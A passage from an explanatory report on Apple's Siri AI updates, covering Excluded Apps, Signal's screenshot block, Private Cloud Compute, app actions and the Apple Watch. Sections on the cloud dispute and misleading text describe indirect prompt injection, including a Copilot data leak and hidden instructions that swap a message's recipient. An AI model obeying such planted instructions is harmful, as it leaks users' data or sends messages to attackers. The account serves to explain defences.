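| Siri stops using information from the app to personalise the user's experience or make suggestions in other apps | Apple's privacy text |
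| Siri AI cannot read or reply to messages, if the app is Messages | EFF |
| On-screen awareness stops working in the app | EFF |
| The app's content does not go to Apple's servers with a request | Inferred by anoni.net from EFF's account |
| The app's content disappears from ordinary searches | Inferred by anoni.net; Kasiya says it can happen |

The row on on-screen awareness matters most for Signal users, because they could not block this access at launch. Apple's wording is broad enough to include it, but Apple does not mention the screen when it describes the list. EFF regards the lost features as a sign that the setting works. That is reasonable, but a refusal from Siri AI shows only that it won't answer from the app, and is weaker evidence about what the rest of the system reads in the background.

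The inference about servers is also sound, because Siri AI cannot send anything from a chat it cannot read. However, the user can still put the same information into a request. Someone who excludes Signal and then tells Siri AI, "Remind me that Ana is in hospital," has passed on what Ana wrote, and the request may go to Private Cloud Compute.

The list is also all-or-nothing for each app. Some people would like Siri to send a text while they are driving but not to search years of old messages, and excluding Messages stops both. Turning off Show Content in Search for Messages might come closer to what they want, if that switch still works as it did at launch, but it would leave on-screen awareness available.

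Excluding an app probably does not affect information Siri AI has already taken from it. If Siri AI quoted a Signal message in an answer on 1 November and the user excluded Signal a week later, the quotation would presumably remain in the Siri app's history, where conversation recall could find it. Apple does not address this case. A cautious user who excludes an app may also want to delete any old Siri conversations that drew on it.

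### Search and people who do not use Siri AI

Apple's notes mention Search alongside Siri but do not explain how excluding an app affects an ordinary search. Presumably, if a user excludes a notes app, searching Spotlight for a word in one of its notes will no longer bring up that note. It is less clear whether the app itself would still appear when someone types its name. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, updated the same day as the release, does not mention Excluded Apps.

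If the natural reading is right, users lose a convenience and may not gain much privacy from that part of the setting. Apple says the information it receives from searches does not include results showing files or content on the device, so typing a word into Spotlight to find a note was already fairly private. Apple may have covered both Siri and Spotlight with one setting because they now share an interface and an index. A user can check the effect in a minute by searching for an unusual word before and after excluding the app.

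Even less is certain about people who have turned Siri AI off or whose devices can't run it. According to anoni.net, Apple's support pages did not say on 2 November whether these people can see Excluded Apps, or whether it changes Search and suggestions for them. The release notes list the setting under Siri AI, which suggests that it may be only for people who use the new assistant. Apple's privacy text suggests otherwise, because it covers everyone who uses Siri and recommends Excluded Apps as a general way to stop Siri from using an app's information, without saying that Siri AI must be on.

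The privacy text seems the better guide, since it gives users instructions and is more specific than a heading. But it also describes a separate switch, Use with Siri, for apps built for older versions of Siri, so Apple may divide the controls in a way it has not explained.

Siri Classic has one documented advantage for people who mainly want to avoid cloud processing. Apple says that when Siri AI is off, requests do not go to Private Cloud Compute, and the device handles them whenever possible. However, Apple's servers still process some requests, and the device may send information to help with them, such as the names of contacts and installed apps.

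### Other people in the conversation

One person's Excluded Apps list does not change the permissions on anyone else's phone. If five friends share a Signal group and one of them excludes Signal, Siri AI cannot read the group on that person's phone, but it may still read the same messages on the other four. anoni.net infers that a message could leave one of those phones when its owner asks Siri AI about the chat.

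An app's developer can do more, because a change to the app reaches every participant who updates it. On 20 November Signal announced that it would restrict assistants built into iOS 27 and Android from capturing chats. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, compares the problem to Microsoft's Recall, a feature that stored screenshots of Windows users' activity and that Signal had blocked the year before. She argues that apps have to work within the conditions set by the three main consumer operating systems, and calls the spread of AI agents through those systems an existential threat to Signal.

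On the iPhone, Signal's new setting is called Block Siri AI. It blocks screenshots inside the app and in the small previews that appear when the user switches between apps, according to anoni.net's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). This works against on-screen awareness because the assistant gets its information by capturing the screen. Users also can't take screenshots of their own chats while the setting is on.

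Signal's block is on by default, and Klosowski (2026) welcomes it in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* as "a useful new barrier". The default makes the block much easier for the group of five to use than Excluded Apps. They only have to update Signal and leave the setting alone, whereas all five would have to find the Excluded Apps setting and use it.

Signal's Mac app has no such protection, so Mac users must add Signal to Excluded Apps themselves. If one of the five people in the group reads it on a Mac without doing this, Siri AI may still have access to everyone's messages there. *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that Signal describes the fix as incomplete and wants a simple way for developers to opt their apps out of AI access.

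That would be better than blocking screenshots, because it would stop the assistant without taking away an ordinary feature. Apple already lets developers keep individual items out of the Spotlight index, but that doesn't cover text on the screen. A full opt-out could prevent many accidental disclosures, but users would still have to trust the other person, who could copy a message into another app and ask Siri AI about it there. CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* raises the broader question of whether people can protect their conversations at all once their correspondents turn on AI assistants.

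### The dispute over Private Cloud Compute

Apple responds to the concern about encrypted messages by saying that sending data to Private Cloud Compute is much safer than sending it to an ordinary server. If Apple's promises about storage, access and outside inspection hold, a message sent there is exposed only briefly, to a machine whose operator cannot read the message.

In Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, published in June, Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, welcomed Apple's openness to inspection. He said that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing specifications and opening systems to researchers and regulators at least lets others check Apple's claims. This is better than a promise alone, although the protection depends on experts doing those checks.

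Before Apple's June announcement, The Information reported that some of Siri's cloud processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, according to Scientific American. In July, Tom's Guide's *Siri AI may be privacy-first* described this arrangement as fact and said that Apple sets the rules against storing data, while Nvidia's Confidential Computing hardware keeps others from reaching the data during processing. Scientific American wrote in June that the security of this mixed system would rest largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to the same inspection as the rest of Private Cloud Compute.

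This kind of hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to stop even the owner of a machine from looking inside it. But users now have to trust Nvidia's hardware as well as Apple's design, and a flaw in either could expose data.

Portnoy and Klosowski question whether TEEs on servers solve the problem for secure messaging. They are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the device. Their objection doesn't depend on Private Cloud Compute being insecure. End-to-end encryption is supposed to mean that only the participants' devices can read a message, and a server that reads it is an exception even if it deletes the message immediately.

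Much of the disagreement is therefore about who should decide whether data goes to Apple's servers. Apple's argument is about what happens to data once it is there, while EFF wants users to be able to stop certain data from being sent. Even if Apple is right about its servers, EFF still has a case for giving users that choice. Apple concedes much of that case with Excluded Apps, which lets users keep an app's content away from Siri AI however secure Apple believes its servers to be.

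An attacker could also trick the assistant into misusing its access, a risk that neither side's argument about servers covers. An email or web page can contain hidden instructions, and a model may follow them as if they came from the user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Scientific American that AI agents greatly expand the opportunities for such attacks, because a chain of permissions connects the model to many apps and services.

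In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could plant instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. When the recipient later asked Copilot about something unrelated, it followed the instructions and leaked data through an image that loaded automatically, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Siri AI also combines private data, untrusted text and the ability to send things, though the Copilot attack does not show that Siri AI has the same weakness.

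Excluded Apps should reduce this risk somewhat. If a user excludes Signal, Siri AI can't read their Signal messages, so it can't leak them or follow malicious instructions in them. The attacker could still use any app that isn't on the list, and most people will probably leave Mail off it because searching email is one of the assistant's most useful functions.

### The missing on-device option

EFF also wants an option to use only the AI features that run on the device. Samsung offers one for its Galaxy AI features, and before iOS 27 EFF had asked Apple and Google to do the same. With an on-device mode, users could let Siri AI search everything, knowing that nothing went to a server for AI processing. They would not have to work out which requests stay on the phone or think of each sensitive app in advance, as Excluded Apps requires.

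In June, someone asked in the Apple developer forum thread *Apple Intelligence Management* whether organisations could allow Apple Intelligence on their devices but prevent it from using the cloud. An Apple product manager replied that Apple provides no way to restrict devices to the on-device features, but that organisations can manage or turn off individual features that may use Private Cloud Compute or outside services. The manager also promised more management options for Siri AI in later test versions, so what Apple offers may have changed since then. But EFF was still asking for the option in a post on 28 October, two days after 27.2 came out.

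Apple has not given a reason in that thread. A likely obstacle is that Siri AI does much of its harder work on the servers, so a version without them would be noticeably less capable, especially on older phones. Apple should warn users about this rather than withhold the option, since EFF has already accepted that more control may mean fewer features. Until Apple offers such a mode, the closest substitute is a long list of excluded apps for people who want to keep Siri AI, and Siri Classic for those who don't.

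### The comparison with Gemini on Android

EFF compared Apple's new setting with the controls for Gemini, Google's assistant, on Android phones. Gemini has three relevant controls, according to anoni.net's account of the comparison:

- **Connected Apps** lists the apps that Gemini can access directly. Users open the Gemini app, tap their profile picture and go to Settings > Personal Intelligence > Connected Apps.
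- **Device Assistance**, in the same list, lets Gemini read notifications.
- **Use screen and app data**, under Device controls > Screen context, lets Gemini read what is on the screen.

EFF likes that users must opt in before Gemini can access a connected app, but finds the process less intuitive than Apple's. Signal does not support these connections, so Gemini can't read Signal content this way. It may still see messages in notifications or on the screen if the user has turned on those features.

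Users can turn off each of those two features only for all apps at once, whereas Apple's list lets them block on-screen awareness for Signal and keep it for a recipe app. Gemini also needs Device Assistance for basic tasks such as setting a timer, and EFF thinks most people already have it on for that reason. EFF wants Google to let users block notification reading and screen reading for individual apps.

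Apple therefore has the better control for someone who knows which apps are sensitive. Google has the better default for connected apps, because users have to agree to those connections first, while Apple excludes no apps until the user adds them to Excluded Apps.

In its earlier post, EFF reported that Google stored Gemini conversations by default, that human reviewers might read them, and that Google kept conversations for 72 hours even when users turned the history off. Google said that it did not review those temporary copies or use them to improve its AI, but EFF found no technical limit that would stop Google from reading them. Apple claims that Private Cloud Compute has such a limit. Google may have changed its practices since the post, which uses older names for some of the settings.

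### Sharing audio and text to train Apple's models

The choice to share data for training predates 27.2, having come with the first public release on 14 September. When users turn on Siri AI, they see a setup screen about helping to improve Siri and Apple Intelligence, where they can choose "Share Audio and Text" or "Not Now".

Reporters disagreed about how much this changed, though their accounts are compatible. Tsai quotes AppleInsider's Amber Neely, who called it a reversal because Apple had previously assured customers that it did not need their data to train its AI. He also quotes 9to5Mac's Chance Miller, who wrote that Apple would collect the same types of data as before from people who opted in, but would now use that data to train its Foundation Models as well as Siri and Dictation. Apple had long asked for recordings to improve Siri, and it can now also use them to help train the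 general models behind Apple Intelligence.

When people agree to share their data, Apple says it collects, stores and reviews the audio and text of what they say to Siri, Dictation and Translate, as well as their conversation history if they use the Siri app. AppleInsider noted that "review personnel" may examine the data, but couldn't tell whether these are Apple's employees or contractors. Apple attaches the data to a random identifier, which changes several times an hour, instead of to the user's account. This makes it harder to link recordings to a person, but it doesn't remove a name that someone says aloud.

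Apple says that it syncs the conversation history between a user's devices with end-to-end encryption, so that Apple cannot read it. This is what Apple meant in June when it said that the app syncs "privately". However, a user who opts in to training gives Apple a copy of the history. If Siri AI has quoted a friend's message in an answer, that copy could include the friend's words, although only the user agreed to share anything. Excluding the messaging app should prevent this in future conversations.

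Users who change their minds can turn off Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence under Settings > Privacy & Security > Analytics & Improvements. A separate setting, Help Apple Improve Search, is under Settings > Search. It lets Apple store the searches people make through Siri, such as requests to play an album or look something up on the web, and use them to improve Search and Siri. Apple stores these searches if either setting is on, so users who chose "Not Now" still have to turn off Help Apple Improve Search to opt out.

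## Actions across apps and the changes in Messages, Photos, FaceTime and Apple Music

Siri AI can search apps and also take actions in them, such as sending a message or adding a stop to a route. Version 27.2 probably added no new app actions, but it added Suggestions in Messages, which offer an action without the user asking. iOS 27.3, which Apple was still testing at the end of November, includes a much larger expansion of app actions.

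### How Siri AI acts in an app

Siri AI acts in an app by choosing among operations that the app's developer has declared, rather than by pressing buttons as a person would. Apple calls each declared operation an app intent. In its App Schemas session, Apple explains that an intent describes what the app can do, what details it needs and when it is safe to run.

Developers match each intent to a schema, as they do for the content that Siri AI searches. Apple groups these schemas into domains, such as mail, photos and messages. The schema for sending a message, for instance, requires a recipient and text.

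Apple demonstrates this with UnicornChat, its sample messaging app. The presenter tells Siri to ask Glow, one of the app's unicorn contacts, for film recommendations. Siri recognises this as a request to send a message, finds Glow, and passes the recipient and text to UnicornChat. The app's code then sends the message without opening the app on screen.

The model interprets the request, and ordinary software carries it out. Siri AI can still misunderstand a request and message the wrong person. However, if an app lets Siri send messages but not delete them, no wording of the request should make Siri delete one.

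Siri AI can ask for details the user leaves out, and apps can add their own questions. In a second session, Apple shows its sample music app asking the user to name a new timer if another is already running, to avoid confusing the two. Apple advises developers to ask questions sparingly, because too many make the assistant tedious to use.

### A request that spans two apps

Apple's example of a request that crosses apps is "email my wife this reply from Bubbles". The user says it while looking at a conversation with Bubbles, another unicorn, in UnicornChat. Siri AI has to take roughly these steps:

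1. It works out which message "this reply" means. UnicornChat has linked each message on the screen to the matching item in its data, so Siri can identify the message itself as well as the visible words.
2. It works out who "my wife" is, presumably from the user's contacts, and finds her email address.
3. It gets the message from UnicornChat in a form that another app can use. Apple calls this content transfer, and the developer has to build support for it.
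4. It chooses the mail app's operation for sending an email and fills in the recipient and the text.
5. It may ask the user to confirm, and then the mail app sends the email.

Apple explains the first and third steps in detail. The others follow from the way it describes actions in general.

The request depends on work by both apps' developers. If UnicornChat had not linked its messages to its data, Siri AI would have only the text on the screen. It could perhaps email the visible part of a long reply, but not the part the user had scrolled past.

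Apple's sessions do not explain how Siri AI plans a request that needs several operations. A developer asked about this in *App Intents*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, and also asked how Siri handles operations that take minutes to finish. The answers matter when one operation fails after another has finished. For example, if a user asks Siri AI to text Ana a restaurant's address and add the dinner to the calendar, the calendar step could fail after the text is sent. Siri AI would then need to tell the user which step it completed.

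### When Siri AI asks before acting

Siri can ask for confirmation before an action that would significantly affect the user's data or the outside world. Apple's example is a request to cancel next week's expedition in CometCal, its sample calendar app. A mistaken action can be harder to undo than a wrong answer, especially if other people have seen the result. Apple says confirmation protects people from unintended side effects, which it calls a known risk with large language models.

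Siri is more likely to ask before acting when the action affects other people. For example, it may change a personal event without asking, but ask before changing an event with attendees, such as "Crew Lunch".

Siri treats items as private by default. Developers must specify when the owner has shared an item or made it public, and keep that information up to date. If a calendar app does not do this, Siri AI might move a meeting of ten people as readily as it would move a dentist's appointment.

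Apple says only that Siri "can" or "may" ask in these cases, so users cannot predict exactly when it will. Asking before every action would not necessarily be safer, because people who see the same prompt many times a day tend to approve it without reading it.

Siri AI may also need permission to use another company's app. According to Cult of Mac's description of the third test version of iOS 27, if a user asks about an electric car's battery level, Siri asks for permission to consult the relevant app before answering. That permission covers access to the app, but not necessarily every later action there.

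### Misleading text in messages and web pages

Confirmation also matters for indirect prompt injection, since an assistant that can act gives attackers more to aim at than private data.

NowSecure's *iOS 27 security* (2026) summarises Apple's advice to developers on this risk. In one type of attack, the user asks an assistant to message a contact, and hidden instructions replace the recipient with the attacker. This is easy to miss because the user asked for a message and only the recipient is wrong.

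According to NowSecure, Apple also told developers that attackers can defeat probabilistic protections and that only deterministic controls give auditable guarantees. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions is a probabilistic protection, since it works most of the time at best. A rule in ordinary code that no message leaves the phone until the user taps a button is deterministic, because it applies whatever the model has read.

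By that standard, Siri AI's confirmations are a strong protection if fixed rules trigger them, but a weaker one if the model does. Apple's session leaves this unclear. Even a confirmation triggered by a fixed rule helps only if it shows the real recipient and the user checks it.

According to Fox News, RSAC Research reported that this kind of manipulation succeeded in 76% of 100 tests on an earlier Apple model, the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence. RSAC Research told Apple in October 2025, and says that Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The tests came before Siri AI, so they don't measure how often an attack on it would succeed. But they are a good reason not to rely on the model alone to recognise a malicious instruction.

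### Tests of multi-step requests

iDrop News' *Meet Siri AI* describes the fullest published example of a task across several apps, from Apple's June presentation. Apple's Mike Rockwell asked Siri where a concert was, and realised the venue was near his friend Jeff's new home. Rockwell did not have Jeff's address in his contacts, so he asked Siri to find it, and Siri got it from an old message. He then asked for directions to the venue with a stop at Jeff's place. In another exchange, Siri searched his photos and added the ones of particular people to a shared album.

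Rockwell made a separate request for each step, so he could check each answer before going on. The AI Track's *Apple Introduces Siri AI at WWDC 2026* relays a similar success from a hands-on demonstration, in which Siri found a podcast recommendation in Messages, then opened the podcast app when asked to play it.

Carrying out several instructions from a single sentence is harder, because Siri AI has to divide up the task itself. Maxam (2026), in *This is everything Apple's new Siri can do after iOS 27.2 update*, reports that the YouTube channel "at home" showed it doing this, as well as identifying a film from a TikTok video and opening it in Apple TV. The article, which its publisher labels as researched with AI, is not fully reliable, since it wrongly lists the five languages that arrived in 27.2 as additions in 27.3. The video is better evidence that these requests can work, but a video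 about what an assistant can do is unlikely to dwell on failed attempts.

Results with other companies' apps were less consistent. In July, Cult of Mac reported that the developer Max Weinbach had got a test version of Siri AI to work with Tesla cars, but not in every case. Apple or Tesla may have fixed the problem since. Engadget also tried a test version and called Siri AI practical but plain. Its reviewer's trouble with Gmail would also affect actions, since Siri AI has to find an email before it can forward it.

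These reports do not establish a success rate, but long requests are difficult because each step adds another chance of a mistake. If Siri AI got each step right 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps were unrelated, it would complete a four-step task about 81% of the time. At 90% per step, it would complete the task about 66% of the time. A user who goes one step at a time, as Rockwell did, can correct a mistake before it affects the next step.

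### Which actions are new

Siri AI could already act in apps in September. The launch notes, reproduced by 9to5Mac, list app actions among Siri AI's capabilities, and Apple's iOS 27 page names Messages, Music and Reminders.

Apple's notes for macOS 27.2 list no new app actions. The closest entry adds Write with Siri, an existing feature, to Mail's formatting bar. For the iPhone, TechRadar's *iOS 27.2 has landed with a wealth of updates* highlights broader personal context and more languages as the improvements to Siri. So 27.2 probably added no app actions on the Mac or iPhone, although Apple does not always list small changes.

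The update may still have made the old actions more useful. Siri AI can now see who was invited to a calendar event, so it may be able to message everyone invited to Thursday's budget review. With conversation recall, it may also be able to give directions to a restaurant it suggested last week. Both examples are inferences from how the features work, and Apple has not demonstrated either.

### The expansion in iOS 27.3

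The first test version of iOS 27.3 was available by 3 November, when Hardy (2026), in *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, reported on it. Edwards (2026), in *Apple releases iOS 27.3 beta 1 with major new features*, lists several new actions:

- In Messages, Siri AI can schedule a text or unsend one.
- In Mail, it can unsubscribe the user from promotional emails.
- In Safari, it can move, sort and close open tabs.

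Safari could already use Apple Intelligence to group tabs by topic in iOS 27.0, so part of that change is that users can ask Siri to do it. James (2026), in *Apple Calendar users are getting two new features with iOS 27.3*, reports that Siri AI will also be able to do more in Calendar.

Maxam, citing 9to5Mac, names ten apps in the expansion: Calendar, Files, Mail, Maps, Messages, Notes, Photos, Reminders, Safari and Weather. One of Apple's examples is archiving files the user has not opened for over a year. That request could affect hundreds of files, so a clear confirmation would be more useful there than for one text message.

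Other companies' apps are also due to gain more. Until now, Siri has mainly been able to use operations that fit Apple's schemas. When the developer of a time-tracking app asked what to do when the schemas fit poorly, Apple's engineers recommended adopting only those that matched, such as the one for timers. That could leave Siri unable to use much of such an app.

With 27.3, Apple is giving developers an early preview of a way to connect any app's content and actions to Siri AI. Edwards suggests that users could eventually check deliveries, book tables or place orders this way. Developers will also get Skills, which combines several actions to handle a complicated request. Maxam reports that Apple says the wider app support will start reaching customers in a few months, so installing 27.3 alone won't provide it.

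Maxam also reports usage limits on some demanding features, including complex multi-step actions. Eligible iCloud+ plans, which start at $2.99 a month, raise the limits. Timers, alarms and other basic requests still work after a user reaches a limit. These limits are consistent with Apple's June statement that features using its large server models could have daily limits, and they suggest that Siri AI handles at least some complex multi-step actions on servers.

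Apple had not released 27.3 to the public by 30 November, when James described its Calendar changes as still to come. Maxam expected the release in the first half of December.

Maxam relays a TechRepublic report that Apple is developing an agent that could browse the web and control apps as a capable person does. Such an agent might not need developers to declare operations in advance. That would let it work with far more apps, but would also remove a useful limit on what the assistant can do by mistake.

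### Suggestions in Messages

The user tells Siri AI which app action to take. The Suggestions feature in Messages instead offers an action based on the conversation, which the user accepts with one tap. *Everything new in iOS 27.2* (Pandey, 2026) calls Suggestions "Suggested Actions".

Messages can offer to create a calendar event when two people arrange to meet, or a reminder when one of them mentions a task, according to van Genabith. Apple's description, which Christoffel quotes, also includes creating a note.

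YugaTech's *Apple Intelligence Comes to Messages, Mail, Calendar, Phone App* explains that when someone asks for photos, Messages can also search the user's library by the keywords, places and people in the chat. If a friend writes, "Can you send me the pictures of Leo at the beach?", Messages could use "Leo" and "beach" to find likely photos. The user would still need to check them before sending, particularly if the library includes two people called Leo.

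In the June test version, some suggestions appeared directly below the relevant message and others in the top row of the keyboard, according to All Things How. A nearly correct suggestion is riskier than an irrelevant one, which the user can ignore. For example, if a friend writes "next Friday" and means the Friday after this one, a user who taps too quickly could schedule dinner for the wrong date.

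Apple announced Suggestions for iOS 27, removed the feature during the summer beta, and brought it back in 27.2. The September notes are consistent with this, since they list suggestions in Mail, such as directions to a restaurant the user has booked, but none in Messages. Christoffel used the feature during the beta and counted it among his favourite AI features, partly because it did not feel like AI. This is one regular user's opinion and does not establish how often the suggestions were right.

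Suggestions use Apple Intelligence but work without the user opening Siri AI, so they may stay on when Siri AI is turned off. This is more likely because Dormann found that choosing Siri Classic did not change the other AI settings on the same page.

Suggestions needed a device that supports Apple Intelligence and at first worked only in English, according to All Things How. The language limit may still apply, since Apple's Japanese notes for 27.2 omit the feature, but Van Genabith described it to German readers without mentioning a limit.

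### Photos, FaceTime and Apple Music

The other changes in these apps have much less to do with the assistant:

| App | Change in the 27.2 updates | Connection with Apple's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Suggestions | Uses Apple Intelligence, but not Siri AI |
| Photos and Image Playground | SynthID labels | Marks AI-generated and substantially edited images |
| Photos | Changes to shared albums | None apparent |
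| FaceTime | Dual Capture in group calls | None apparent |
| Apple Music | New icon | None |

TechRadar reports that Apple now adds SynthID labels to pictures made in Image Playground, its image generator, and to substantially edited photos. SynthID, a watermarking system from Google DeepMind, slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people can't see.

Labels are likely to appear on photos edited with Extend, which generates scenery beyond the original edges, or Spatial Reframing, which simulates moving the camera. Both tools arrived in iOS 27.0. An ordinary crop probably doesn't count as a substantial edit. A label is evidence that software generated or altered part of a picture, but a missing label doesn't show that a photo is genuine, because many other editing tools don't add one.

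FaceTime group calls now support Dual Capture, which uses the front and back cameras together so a caller can show their face and, for example, the view from a mountain at the same time. TechRadar's wording suggests that the feature already worked in calls between two people. A headline from iClarified, Levytam's outlet, mentions FaceTime links in the update for Apple TV.

The new Apple Music icon is purely a design change. Siri AI could already take actions in the Music app at launch.

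## Siri AI on Apple Watch

Siri AI on the Apple Watch can do much of what it does on the iPhone, but only if the watch is paired with a supported iPhone. It was very slow in test versions during the summer of 2026. The watch's 27.2 update makes replies faster, but Apple does not appear to have said by how much, and there seem to be no published speed tests.

Apple's user guide suggests asking the watch "Where is next week's dance class?" or what the user last added to a particular note, as well as general questions, such as the best time of year to visit Japan. Users can swipe down on an answer and tap Show More for details, or activate Siri again to ask a follow-up question. They can also continue a conversation on another device. TechRepublic's *Apple Releases watchOS 27 Beta Ahead of Siri AI Rollout* gives the example of someone who checks a ferry schedule on an iPhone and continues the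 conversation on the watch.

### Which watches and iPhones it needs

Apple's June pages disagreed about whether the Apple Watch Series 9 supports Siri AI. The user guide settles the question by including it. In its September announcement of the Series 12, Apple (2026) gives the same list of watches for watchOS 27 itself, so any watch that can run watchOS 27 can also run Siri AI. The iPhone requirements differ much more:

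| Software or feature | Watch | Paired iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| watchOS 27 | Series 9 or later, SE 3, Ultra 2 or later | iPhone 11 or later, or iPhone SE (2nd generation or later) |
| Siri AI | the same watches | iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 15 Pro Max, or iPhone 16 or later |
| Siri Recap and Live Rewind, due in late 2026 | Series 12 or Ultra 4 | iPhone 16 or later, except the iPhone 16e |

A new Series 12 paired with a standard iPhone 15 therefore runs watchOS 27 without Siri AI, while a three-year-old Series 9 paired with an iPhone 16 gets both. Siri AI is not available to children under 13 or on watches in the European Union. It also has daily usage limits, according to Apple's September announcement; the company's June overview had left this unclear. The limits can vary with the complexity of the request and demand on Apple's systems.

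watchOS 27 dropped several watches that could run the previous version. iThinkDifferent's *Which Apple Watch models support Siri AI in watchOS 27* lists the Series 6, 7 and 8, the SE 2 and the first Ultra. Some owners objected, since the iPhone does much of the work for Siri AI anyway. When iPhone in Canada's *Here’s Why Your Apple Watch Won’t Get New Siri AI* (2026) covered the question, Apple's explanation was that Siri AI and the new tap gestures work best with the S9 and S10 chips.

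The Series 9, which introduced the S9 chip in 2023, was the first Apple Watch that could process some Siri requests itself, such as starting a workout. Apple may rely on that ability for part of each Siri AI request, which would explain the cutoff. Older watches might still be able to run Siri AI in some form.

### Problems in the test versions

In *Siri AI will make the Apple Watch a fully-fledged AI wearable*, published in June, Hall (2026) called Siri AI the biggest change to the watch in a long time. The first two test versions of watchOS 27 did not include Siri AI. It arrived in the third, on 6 July, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Comes to Apple Watch in watchOS 27 Beta 3* (2026).

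Early results were mixed. One MacRumors reader, whose phone was several rooms away, got a healthier ice cream recipe from the watch, then had Siri add the ingredients to a shopping list in Reminders and the recipe to Notes. eWeek's *Siri AI Lands in the watchOS 27 Public Beta* (2026) summarised a test by The Verge, in which Siri AI handled reminders, follow-up questions and searches of personal information, but sometimes responded slowly, needed more careful wording or sent the user to the phone. eWeek added that reports differed on whether earlier conversations consistently appeared on the watch.

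Hall's verdict on July and August was much harsher. On 3 September, Hall (2026), in *We need to talk about Siri AI for Apple Watch*, wrote that Siri had been "remarkably unusable" in the test versions. He reported these faults:

- Siri was slow and unresponsive.
- At times it could not set alarms or create reminders.
- Setting a timer took so long that he advised cooks to subtract at least 30 seconds from the time they wanted.
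- It was very slow to control HomeKit accessories, such as lights and other devices in the home.
- Other ordinary tasks, including starting a workout and sending a text, were slow too.

Most of these are tasks people do on a watch because it should be quicker than taking out a phone. The older Siri could already do them, so the new version was worse for anyone who mainly used Siri for timers.

Hall wrote in the same article that he thought the eighth test version, released a few days earlier, had fixed all of his problems. He called the difference "night-and-day" and said he enjoyed using the watch to answer his eight-year-old son's questions. But he warned that others might still have the problem, and a 9to5Mac reader commented that Siri was still slow on an Apple Watch Ultra 2 with the latest test version. Eight people liked the comment. A few good days after two months of trouble are weak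 evidence of a complete fix, so it is hard to tell how well Siri AI worked on most watches when Apple released it on 14 September.

### Where the watch's requests go

A request from the watch can involve the watch, the paired iPhone and Apple's servers. Apple documents parts of this route, but does not appear to have described all of it. For the question about next week's dance class, it probably works like this:

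1. The watch hears the question and sends it to the iPhone over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, either as sound or as text.
2. The iPhone may send the request to Private Cloud Compute to work out how to answer it.
3. The iPhone searches its index for the class and finds the calendar event.
4. A model on the iPhone or on Apple's servers turns the event into an answer.
5. The iPhone sends the answer to the watch, which displays it or reads it aloud.

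The first and last steps add a delay that requests made on the phone don't have. The watch and phone must be connected, and a weak connection can make them resend data. The second and fourth steps may each involve sending data over the internet, and the servers take time to run a large model. A model running on the phone also takes a moment to produce an answer.

The second step could slow down even simple requests. Apple said in an older description of Apple Intelligence that a model on the device decided whether a task needed a server. But according to the privacy text Apple published with 27.2, Private Cloud Compute can make that decision for Siri requests. If that applies to timers, a request to set one could travel from the watch to the phone, on to a server and back before the countdown starts.

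Even so, a round trip like this normally takes a second or two at most, so a 30-second delay suggests a fault, such as a lost connection or a request that failed and had to start again. Hall's experience fits this explanation, since a software update fixed the problem for him without new hardware.

There is good evidence that the iPhone does much of the processing. MacRumors reported that Siri AI on the watch relies on a nearby iPhone for processing, and iPhone in Canada wrote that the phone does the heaviest work. Apple's *watchOS 27 Release Notes*, reproduced in iClarified's *watchOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), confirm this for the more expressive voices, which use models on the paired phone. Only newer iPhones can produce these voices, so a watch could sound different after its owner buys a new phone.

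Battery life is a likely reason for this design. In the developer forum thread *Fondation Models + Core AI on watchOS*, an Apple engineer explained that the watch, as a small device with a limited battery, is not suited to running larger models. Smaller models can run on the watch without a phone or an internet connection, and other companies' apps can use them, whether or not Siri AI does.

### Using the watch without the phone nearby

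It is less clear whether Siri AI works when the owner leaves the iPhone at home and the watch has its own mobile connection. Apple's user guide requires a paired iPhone, while its June material required one nearby. A developer asked Apple about this, and whether any of the assistant works offline, in the forum thread *Are supported Apple Watch models able to access SiriAI*.

The watch can probably reach Apple's servers without the phone. Workout Buddy, which uses Apple Intelligence to encourage people during exercise, works without the phone nearby if the watch has Wi-Fi or a mobile connection. In *Can any Apple Watch running WatchOS 27 access PCC via Foundation Models?*, a developer writes, citing Apple's documentation, that third-party apps can use Private Cloud Compute on every watch that runs watchOS 27. The developer assumes that the phone plays no part in those requests.

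Siri AI could use the same direct route for a general question, such as why some stars become black holes. A personal question is harder, because the answer may be in an email or note that only the phone has indexed. Before Siri AI reached the watch, iDrop News' *The Fashionably Late watchOS 27 Beta 2 Has Arrived* asked whether Apple would store a full index on the watch. Apple's notes for 27.2 describe some information as coming "from your phone", which suggests that the watch does not hold a full index.

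The MacRumors reader's experience does not settle the question, because the phone was several rooms away and the two devices could still have connected over the home's Wi-Fi. A clearer test would be to switch the phone off, leave home with a cellular watch, and ask Siri one general question and one about an old email.

### What watchOS 27.2 changed

Apple's watchOS 27.2 release notes, quoted in *watchOS 27.2 available now for Apple Watch, here’s what’s new* (Christoffel, 2026), list conversation recall, the new sources of personal information and the Excluded Apps setting, as on the Mac. They also list better results from the phone's Safari history and Reading List.

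Recall is especially useful on a watch because scrolling through old conversations on a small screen is awkward. A user could ask for the name of a restaurant mentioned in an earlier conversation instead of looking for it. Recall only works if the watch or phone can access that conversation, so the inconsistent syncing that eWeek described in July could cause problems if it persists.

Apple's wording makes clear that the Safari data comes from the phone. The voicemails and attached photos probably do too, since the phone already holds and indexes them. If so, the watch gained these sources mainly because the phone did.

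Excluded Apps may work similarly. If the phone searches Signal or Mail for the watch, excluding either app on the phone should keep its contents out of answers on both devices. It is unclear whether the watch also has its own list. Someone who excludes an app can check whether the exclusion applies on the watch by asking the watch about something that appears only in that app.

The watch update also depends on the phone update. Christoffel advises installing iOS 27.2 first, then watchOS 27.2 through the Watch app on the iPhone. This order makes sense if the two devices share the work, but it makes it harder to tell which update caused an improvement.

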